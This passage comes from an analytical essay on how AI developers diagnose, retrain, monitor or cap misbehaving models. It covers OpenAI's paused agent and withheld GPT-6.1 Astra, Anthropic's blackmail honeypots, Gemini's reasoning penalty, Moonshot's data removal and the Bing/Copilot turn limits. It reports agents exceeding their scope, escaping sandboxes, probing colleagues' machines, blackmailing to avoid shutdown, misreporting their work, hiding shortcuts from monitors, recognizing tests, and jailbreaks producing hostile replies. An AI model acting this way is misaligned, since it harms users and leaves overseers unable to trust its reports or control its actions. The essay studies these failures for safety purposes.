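OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to build tests meant to resemble real tasks in length and content. It reports, without giving figures, that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in actual use. This is encouraging because the model could have learned to pass the tests without improving elsewhere.

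The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the new model to remember them, and reports that the model stayed within its instructions for longer. Unlike the reminders in *ContextEcho*, this training doesn't require anyone to decide when to intervene.

OpenAI also built a monitor that checks a whole session for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. Like OpenAI's monitor for its Astra models, it can pause the session for the user to review. Users gained a better view of the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

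### What the replay can establish

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity.

The severity of two of these misses depends on how severity is defined. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it took effect. In the other, the model went looking through other machines without a good reason and tried, but failed, to get into some that belonged to other employees. It is reasonable to call these events minor if severity means the damage done, but the attempted actions are a better guide to what the model might do next time than the lucky outcomes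 are.

The replay was also an imperfect experiment. The model's choices vary from run to run, and OpenAI could not reconstruct each situation exactly, so the model didn't always attempt the same unwanted action again. A rerun without the unwanted action could mean that the new safeguards worked or that the model would not have attempted the action even without them. Repeating each case many times, with and without the safeguards, would reduce this uncertainty.

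After the replay, OpenAI restored limited internal access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of sessions, which OpenAI did not report. If one session in 100 still led to a serious circumvention, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 sessions. Several thousand sessions without one would therefore be strong evidence against a failure rate that low, but a few dozen would not.

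This is one company's account of its own work, and it applied the new training, the monitor and the better tools for users together. Any of them could have produced most of the improvement. OpenAI could separate the training from the monitoring by running the same cases four times:

| | Old monitoring | New monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | The original failure rate | The effect of monitoring alone |
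| **Retrained weights** | The effect of training alone | The combined effect |

The comparison would show whether the monitor is still needed. If the retrained model rarely attempts anything wrong under the old monitoring, OpenAI could relax the new monitor and interrupt users less often. The monitor has to stay if the model makes almost as many attempts as before and the monitor is catching them. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has already been tuning it to cut unnecessary interruptions. To do that safely, it needs to know how much the model has improved.

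The pause covered one model and did not solve the wider problem. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) mentions another disclosure, made in July, that OpenAI models under test had escaped their restricted environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. This applies at an earlier stage than a pause in access, which matters because a model can also take harmful actions during training.

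### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer that finds a fault before release can avoid a rollback. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

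Kanchwala, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. It was less reliable about staying within its authorized scope and about reporting its work to users.

Overstepping and failing to report it honestly are worse together than either is alone. Suppose an agent oversteps in 2% of tasks and honestly reports 90% of those cases, leaving the user unaware of a problem in 0.2% of tasks. If a new version oversteps in 4% of tasks and reports only 60% of those cases, the user is unaware of a problem in 1.6% of tasks. Overstepping has doubled, but unreported overstepping is eight times as frequent. Users and monitors that rely on the agent's own reports would miss most of the increase in overstepping.

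Withholding Astra 6.1 was expensive for OpenAI. The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it alone. A company loses money by holding a model back, and its competitors may take advantage of the delay. Jackson wants governments to assess whether models are safe enough to release. A government would face less commercial pressure, but it would need access to the company's test results, and in this case OpenAI's own tests found the problem.

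Withholding a model has the same limitation as a rollback, because users stay on the previous version. That version was GPT-6 Astra, released in early September. Amelia Glaese, a research vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had taken particular care to teach it to stay within what the user intended. But on the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. According to findings quoted by Jackson, the model used fake identities to deceive software developers.

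The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which may have made it more willing to attack. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the behavior concerning because the model wasn't sure it was in a simulation and also attacked targets it had described as real. Holding back GPT-6.1 spared users a model that had done worse in OpenAI's tests, but the model they kept also had serious problems.

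### What had changed by GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra while working on the faults that had stopped the release. It was therefore relying on further training to correct the behavior, without repeating pretraining. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, seven weeks after confirming that it was withholding GPT-6.1.

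*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly tests of agents at work. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so at least part of that problem remained.

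GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make its good results harder to interpret. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave differently outside tests, and a monitor is less able to catch the difference if the model's reasoning doesn't reveal it.

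OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet to the new model. It also adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, after finding that users could more easily talk it out of refusing. The release therefore combined further training with tighter restrictions, as the return of the long-running model had. Mowshowitz reports comparisons with GPT-6 Astra, the previous release, but not with the withheld GPT-6.1. They show that OpenAI got most alignment results back to roughly the level of Astra, which it had already considered fit for release, but they don't show how much the extra seven weeks improved on GPT-6.1.

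Evidence from outside OpenAI is mixed. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% for alignment on a benchmark of professional work, four times the previous best score. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz still finds that the model often goes beyond what the user wanted, and considers it "pretty misaligned."

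Both findings could be accurate. A medical record is an obvious reason for the model to ask before acting, while an ordinary request contains fewer signs that the model is about to do too much. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also complained of unproductive loops and of tasks the model declared finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements to the model. If so, part of the criticism describes a version the public never received, and testers would have to repeat their work on the released one.

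## Retraining the model and checking the result

An earlier repair at OpenAI is easier to follow than the work on GPT-6.1 Astra because the company published scores from before and after the retraining. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had retrained GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, to respond better to people in distress. The retraining covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

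OpenAI lists five steps: define the problem, start measuring it, review the definitions with outside experts, train the model and adjust the product, then measure again and repeat where needed.

### Defining the fault and building a test

Before a developer can train a model to respond well to distress, someone must define a good response. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the ideal and undesired replies to them. One rule is that the model should not affirm unfounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress. In OpenAI's example, a frightened user writes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, tells the user that no aircraft can do this, and suggests calming exercises and people to contact.

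The failure rate also depends on the guide. A kind reply that doesn't mention professional help might pass under one version and fail under the next, so rewriting the guide can change the rate even if the model stays the same. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing.

These conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, which would be about 630,000 and 1.35 million people. But OpenAI estimates that only one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, so a developer would have to search about 10 million randomly sampled messages to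 find 1,000 of them.

If a model already passes a test almost every time, the test has little room to show improvement, so OpenAI also built a test for each area from more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. However, the failure rates on such a test don't represent ordinary use.

### Writing better responses

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the research. Some wrote ideal responses to prompts about mental health, and some rated the safety of replies from different models. A developer can use such responses in supervised fine-tuning and such ratings in reinforcement learning.

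Which of these stages to repeat depends on where the fault came from. A Google DeepMind team applied Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to a model that had only been pretrained, and found that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seemed to come from those two stages rather than later ones such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the team, which cautions that it may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI blamed the balance of reward signals, so adding better examples without correcting the rewards might not have been enough.

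OpenAI changed the product at the same time, adding routing, break reminders and wider access to crisis hotlines. Users in distress shouldn't have to wait for these changes while the retraining is tested alone, but introducing them together makes it harder to tell how much the retraining achieved.

### Reading OpenAI's results

OpenAI measured the result in three ways. An automated grader scored the old and new versions of GPT-5 on the difficult conversations. Clinicians compared replies from the new version with replies from GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also estimated how much the new version reduced the rate of undesired replies in live use, compared with the August 15 version of GPT-5.

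| Area | Old GPT-5, acceptable replies in test | New GPT-5, acceptable replies in test | Fewer failures in test | Fewer failures in live use | Fewer failures than GPT-4o, by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The fourth column is calculated from the two before it. For psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% of replies to 8%, a cut of 89%. That is the most impressive result and probably the least representative. If a developer picks conversations because the old model handled them badly, the old model will score low by design and almost any new version will look better. The automated grader also used the same taxonomies that guided OpenAI's training, so the score partly measures how well the model learned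 them.

The live figures are closer to what users experienced, but they leave out any relevant conversations that the detection missed. The figure for suicide and self-harm also covers a period in which OpenAI was adding other safeguards, so the new weights may not account for all of the improvement. As in the later safety summaries, OpenAI gave percentage changes without starting rates, so the number of remaining failures is unknown.

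The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39–52% fewer undesired ones from the retrained model than from GPT-4o. This is the most independent of the three measurements, although the reviewers belonged to the group that had advised OpenAI on the work. It can't be compared directly with the other two because it uses a different baseline model.

The clinicians also disagreed with one another about whether a reply was acceptable. They agreed 71–77% of the time, whereas two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Disagreement tends to make an improvement look smaller. Suppose the true share of bad replies falls from 40% to 10%, a cut of 75%, and each clinician independently misjudges 15% of replies. Two clinicians would then agree about 75% of the time, close to the observed rate. They would judge 43% of the old replies and 22% of the new ones to be bad, a measured cut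 of 49%.

The true reduction may therefore have been larger than the clinicians' figures show. But some of their disagreement was probably about what good care looks like, and collecting more ratings would not remove it. A model that satisfies the automated grader 92% of the time meets one written standard more often than the clinicians agreed with each other.

OpenAI also reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, using a new test set based on real situations and chosen because failure was likely. If a retrained model stays safe as a conversation gets longer, the developer no longer needs a turn limit for that fault.

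OpenAI did not specify whether the 95% referred to whole conversations or individual replies. If 95% of whole conversations went well, a user in a difficult conversation had at most a 5% chance of encountering a failure. If 95% of individual replies were acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one bad one. When OpenAI compared versions by conversation length, it tested requests for suicide or self-harm instructions, which are easier to recognize than gradual agreement with a delusion. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

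### When a model learns the test cases

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair at Anthropic that at first improved a test score but little else. In fictional scenarios, the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team measured such misbehavior with honeypots, situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three honeypot tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

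The team considered three causes. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded the misbehavior, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap. The evidence best supported a gap. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats, but in the honeypots the model worked as an agent with tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in fiction. It misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

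The team generated about 10,000 examples of the assistant resisting temptation in honeypots much like the test, then trained the model on them. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

The team then generated new examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. In a third approach, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior on honeypots |
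|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Assistant resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Same, with ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user on a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows have nearly the same score, but Kutasov and colleagues found that one repair worked better than the other. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, although it was trained on only about a twenty-eighth as much text. Its training text included no examples of an AI facing such a temptation, so it could not have passed the honeypots by copying one.

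The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

A released model shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial honeypots, and its rate of blackmail in the test fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The narrow training also made the test less useful, because a good score was no longer much evidence of how the model behaved elsewhere.

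Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as a particular trick for getting past the model's refusals, but they saw blackmail as a symptom of a wider failure. A developer has to decide which kind of fault it is dealing with before choosing the training data, and the earlier search for the trigger should help. If the fault appears with only one kind of request, a narrow repair may be enough.

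What a model learns from examples also depends on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of intended behavior, then gave them examples to imitate. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values if the documents differed. Kutasov and colleagues cut one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

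These results are encouraging, but 19% is still a high rate of blackmail, and the experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published that December. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

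*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. In the study, AI agents searched for retraining methods that would correct ten faults in a model, including deception and flattery. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor, and used the test scores to improve its next attempt. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

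So retraining can change more than a test score. But as the title indicates, these faults were well characterized, and most already had good public tests. When an assistant starts misbehaving in a new way, its developer has to write the test first and may get it wrong, as OpenAI did when it left flattery out of its release tests for GPT-4o.

### When training hides the behavior

Retraining can also make a fault harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning a reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work.

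According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, but signs of shortcuts in the work itself increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% increase roughly reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took about 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement even though the model was cheating more.

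In a comparable run at Google, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant once the reasoning was hidden from the grading, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The experiment was small and did not produce a public model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. But the mechanism should be general, because training discourages whatever the penalty can detect, and leaving out a few words is often easier for a model than solving a hard problem without a shortcut. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

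A model may also reveal less of its reasoning without any such penalty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A drop in openly discussed misbehavior between two versions is weak evidence of a repair, because the newer version may be doing more of its work internally.

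### Removing material from the training data

If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer may try to remove it by taking the relevant material out of the training data. This is especially attractive for a model whose weights anyone can download. People who run such a model on their own machines can leave out the developer's filters and rate limits, and the developer can't withdraw the copies they already have. Since most operational caps are unavailable, any restraint has to be in the weights.

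Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried retraining with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

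The company tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to find a way to run code of its choice. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3, the previous model, solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

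Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57 percentage points over its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the skill evidently came from material that Moonshot kept. A good programmer needs to read code closely, understand what it does and try things until one works, and exploiting a flaw requires those same skills.

Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. By that modest standard, a small reduction can matter. DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, and the removal took Kimi from above that score to below it. A company worried about what an attacker could do with Kimi would care more that it still solved four tasks in five.

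Anyone with enough computing power can train downloadable weights further, so a group that wanted a better hacking model could add security tasks back.

Removing a model's ability to misbehave is different from changing its inclination to do so. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. A model with weaker hacking skills might fail to escape but could be just as inclined to try. To change that inclination, Moonshot would have to train the model to respect the limits of a task, or to stop when it can't finish honestly.

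### Side effects on other behavior

Retraining can change any of a model's replies, whereas a filter acts only on the messages it flags. Suppose a service handles a billion messages, of which 100,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. Retraining improves a fifth of the replies to those messages (20,000) but makes 0.1% of all other replies (about a million) needlessly cautious. Retraining may still be worthwhile, because one bad reply to a person in crisis can do far more damage than one unnecessary warning. But the developer won't discover the needlessly cautious replies if it tests only conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania.

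Training against emotional reliance could easily have this effect. In OpenAI's example, a user prefers talking to AI over real people, and the model replies warmly that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them. That reply suits someone who is withdrawing from friends, but it might be tiresome for someone who has only thanked the chatbot for a recipe. The October figures all concern sensitive conversations, so they can't show whether ordinary ones got worse.

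The format of the training data can also have side effects. Kutasov and colleagues tried to teach Claude its constitution through questions and answers, and separately through ordinary documents. The model recalled facts better and made up less when trained on the documents. The team suspects that a model trained to answer questions about something it hasn't yet learned also learns that an assistant makes up answers.

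The removal probably made Moonshot's model less useful to defenders. The company argues that downloadable models help organizations find flaws in their own software, particularly old systems that few people check. A model that is worse at finding and exploiting flaws is likely to be worse at this work too. The released model still seems good at general coding. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Claude Opus 5.5. Running the unfiltered version on the same test would show whether the removal lowered the score.

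Retraining doesn't always cause side effects. The methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment largely preserved the models' general abilities, partly because the agents had to protect those abilities while reducing the fault. A developer can set a similar requirement by deciding before training how much loss it will accept in each important area. An overall average isn't enough because it can hide a loss in one area. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, matched its predecessor on most alignment tests but reported less honestly on its work.

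### Telling a changed disposition from a better score

The most useful precaution is to keep one set of tests away from everyone working on the repair. A test loses value when the team uses it to choose among many attempts, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose 20 retrained versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 2 percentage points. The best of the 20 will look almost 4 points better than average by luck alone. The team should choose a version with one set of tests and confirm the choice with the set it hasn't seen.

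The reserved tests should differ from the training cases in form as well as wording. Anthropic's advice training was convincing because it used only chats yet improved the behavior of an agent. For a model retrained on conversations about delusions, a good test might be a long coding session in which the user gradually starts to describe the program as alive. The tests should also include harmless conversations that resemble the troubling ones, so that a model can't pass by treating every mention of sadness as an emergency.

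A model may behave well because it recognizes a test. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but it had recognized when it was being tested. Replaying real conversations, with personal details removed, gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario about blackmail does. If the retrained model behaves much worse on the replays than on invented cases of similar difficulty, the developer should doubt its score on the invented cases.

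Google's misapplied penalty shows why the checks should measure what the model does, regardless of what it writes about its intentions. For a coding agent, this means inspecting the finished program for shortcuts. Lindsey's team is also developing monitors that read a model's activations, which could reveal misbehavior that the written reasoning omits. Training against such a monitor could make it unreliable in the same way, so keeping at least one monitor out of training is safer.

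As a last check, the developer can randomly assign live users to the old or new weights, keep the system prompt and filters the same, and have people rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them. If the old version is too dangerous to keep in service, the next best comparison is to replay its recorded conversations through both versions. All raters should use the same guide, because a revised one could by itself produce an apparent improvement.

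| Cases like the training | Cases unlike the training | Live use | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | The disposition has changed, at least in the situations covered |
| Better | No change | No change | The model has learned the training cases |
| Better | No change | Better | Real use resembles the training cases, so the fault may return as use changes |
| Better | Better | No change | The model recognizes tests, or the tests miss what users do |

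OpenAI's repair of GPT-5 comes closest to the first row. The model's automated test scores and the estimates from live use both improved, and clinicians preferred the new replies to those of an older model. The middle column has the weakest support, because the automated tests used the same taxonomies as the training. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models, so a later update that brings the fault back should fail a test before it reaches users.

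## Whether a cap hides the fault

Each of these checks depends on counting failures, and a cap makes failures rarer whether or not the model has improved. A developer with an effective cap may stop hearing about a fault that is still in the weights. Critics give several arguments for why this is dangerous, some well supported and others mostly conjecture.

### The dispute over Bing Chat

In February 2023, days before Microsoft limited conversations with its chatbot to five turns, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published a collection of the chatbot's hostile replies. He argued that it was misaligned, meaning it behaved in ways Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want. When one user asked where a film was showing, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and scolded the user for disagreeing.

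Hubinger thought these failures were worse than ChatGPT's. He suggested that Bing might run on a larger model, and that failures in which a model seems to pursue aims of its own might be harder to remove from larger models. He called this the scary hypothesis, but it was one of several possibilities he offered, including that Microsoft had trained the chatbot to play a different character.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #1*, expected the turn limit to prevent the strangest conversations, but also to hamper people doing research, who would keep losing their context. He could tolerate a chatbot that sometimes behaved erratically, since the user can restart the chat. He thought Bing was a useful warning because it was alarming people while still too weak to do much damage. He worried more that companies would respond with "doomed precautions" that hid later warnings and let everyone believe the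 problem was solved.

He found the most likely explanation in a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had rushed out a version of GPT-4 trained only to imitate sample dialogues, without reinforcement learning from human ratings. Such a model tends to compound its errors, because each strange reply becomes part of the context for the next. ChatGPT, by contrast, had been trained to return to its usual manner. Gwern called cutting conversations short "a crude hack" for avoiding the problem.

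OpenAI put the same underlying model, GPT-4, into ChatGPT that March after much longer training of its own, and the result did not become known for threatening people. If size was the obstacle, OpenAI should have had the same trouble as Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the Bing chatbot's launch that the model needed more training. Both points favor Gwern's explanation, but the comparison is imperfect because Bing's chatbot also had web search and different instructions.

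### Losing sight of the fault

If a cap ends conversations after five turns, nobody learns what the model would have done on the sixth. If a later update makes the fault worse, the developer's records of ordinary use won't show it.

Microsoft's defense of its testing strengthens this argument. Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate sessions, and that it had opened the preview to a limited group to find unusual uses of this kind. If these sessions could be found only through public use, the turn limit prevented Microsoft from finding them.

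Critics doubted that it was the only place. Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again* called the claim disingenuous. Mowshowitz accepted that no hired team can match the whole internet, but thought Microsoft could have tested far better. The hostile messages to a user in India had been public for months. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024) dates that user's forum post to November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release. Yet Mikhail Parakhin wrote that the chatbot had run in several countries for a year without any complaints of this type. Perhaps Microsoft had the evidence but missed it because nobody on the team had read the post.

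The best reply to the concern that a cap hides the fault is that a developer can cap the public service and keep testing the model without the cap. In the earlier example, the service handles 20,000 turns a day past turn 30, and one in 1,000 of them fails. A cap at turn 30 prevents all 20 daily failures but also removes the evidence they provide. If the developer exempts 1% of users, who know about the fault and agree to take part, it will see about 200 late turns a day and about one failure every five days. After retraining, 15 days of the same testing would produce 3,000 late turns. If the failure rate had not changed, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures among them.

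An exemption from the cap is reasonable if the worst outcome is an insult. If the fault could harm a suicidal person, the developer should use simulated users or trained testers, though they will be less varied than the public.

Filters hide a fault less than some other caps do, because the model still writes the bad reply and the developer can store and count it. A filter with good records may even make a fault easier to study, because it picks out the failures from millions of ordinary replies. The developer still has to sample the replies that passed, since the filter's log doesn't include the failures it missed.

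Neither uncapped testing nor a filter's log helps people outside the company. Hubinger collected conversations that users had posted, and a cap reduces the number of those. Mowshowitz's concern about warnings applies mainly to outsiders, because the warnings were meant for the public and for the people who decide how fast to develop AI. Giving independent testers an uncapped version would partly address this concern, but a test report is unlikely to get as much attention as a chatbot declaring its love for a reporter.

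A turn limit certainly destroys evidence, but the idea that a developer has lost track of a serious fault this way is conjecture, because Microsoft published too little about Bing to confirm it or rule it out.

### Less pressure to repair

Bing's replies made headlines. Once a cap ends such coverage, a company has less reason to pay for a repair, and it may keep postponing the work until a new model makes it unnecessary.

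A cap could plausibly delay the repair of a fault by making it less urgent, but the public record can't establish that this happens. Google's pause on Gemini's generation of images of people ran months past its target. The pause may have made the repair less urgent, or the repair may have been hard. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing how long developers took to repair similar faults with and without a cap, and there are too few well-documented cases to do that.

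The pressure that remains probably depends on how much users notice the cap. People complained about the five-turn limit at once, and Microsoft began to loosen it four days later. A silent filter would have bothered fewer of them. But users who dislike a limit are asking the company to lift it, not to fix the fault. Some of Bing's users didn't want it fixed. Kevin Scott, quoted in Gizmodo's *Back From the Dead?*, recalled that people who found the old behavior fun had formed a Reddit group called "Save Sydney", after the chatbot's code name during development.

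Defenders of caps can reply that a good repair takes time. If Gwern was right, haste caused Bing's fault, and a hurried retraining could have added another. Google's misapplied penalty on written reasoning is a reminder that training can hide a fault too. OpenAI used a cap well when it paused its long-running model, because it spent the time building tests from the incidents and retraining the model. For the first few weeks, though, outsiders could not have told this pause from one in which the company did none of that work.

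### Other products with the same weights

A cap protects only the product it is applied to. Programmers who build on the same model through a developer's paid interface may have no turn limit, and a short limit wouldn't work for an agent on a long task.

Solid evidence supports this argument. After X restricted image edits by Grok's public account, Reuters journalists could still get sexualized pictures from the chatbot. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, whose safety training consisted mostly of chats, sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests where they worked as agents. The second case involved a gap in training rather than a cap, but it shows that good behavior in one product can reveal little about behavior in another.

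The reply is that a fault also matters more in some products than in others, so its treatment should vary too. A short turn limit suits a search engine. A company may want a rude character in a video game but not in a tutoring program. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards for different groups of customers.

The reply works only if the people running the other products know about the fault. A programmer can't infer from Bing's turn limit how the model will behave at turn 40 of a conversation on a different service. The developer has to publish what it knows, including the failure rates measured without the cap. For weights that anyone can download, even publishing this isn't enough, because the developer can't make users apply a cap.

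### When the cap is raised

A model's behavior depends on its weights and its context, so lifting a turn limit will bring back the old failures if the weights and the long contexts are the same as before. In practice, developers change other things while the cap is in place, so the outcome is less certain.

Bing is mild evidence against the argument. The chatbot's hostility did not return on the scale of February 2023 as Microsoft raised the limit, though Microsoft's other changes to the chatbot may explain this. Raising a limit in small steps, as Microsoft did, is the best reply to the argument.

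Scott spoke as if the old personality could return. In the same 2023 interview, he hoped that users would soon be able to write part of the system prompt, and said that anyone who wanted the chatbot to be Sydney should be able to have it. He distinguished between lines that a system must not cross and behavior that upsets some people and pleases others. By that standard, some of the behavior that Microsoft's restrictions suppressed was a matter of taste.

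### The Copilot reports of February 2024

A year after the first limits, similar replies appeared in Copilot, the new name for Bing Chat. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, describe a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for answers without emojis, which they said caused them extreme pain. Copilot used an emoji, apologized, and then used emojis three more times. It then said it didn't care if the user lived or died. Bing Chat had told a user almost the same thing in 2023, in one of the replies Hubinger collected.

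Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for. It then suggested that maybe he had nothing to live for and was not a valuable person, and ended the reply with a devil emoji.

*Users Say Microsoft's AI Has Alternate Personality as Godlike Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that users found a prompt that made Copilot claim to be an all-powerful AI and demand worship. Microsoft called this "an exploit, not a feature", according to *Microsoft Copilot has alternate 'god-like' persona*.

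Microsoft similarly said that the disturbing replies as a whole came from a small number of prompts that users had deliberately written to get past its safety systems, and that nobody would see such replies when using Copilot as intended. It had strengthened its filters and was working to detect and block such prompts. Fraser denied using any trick.

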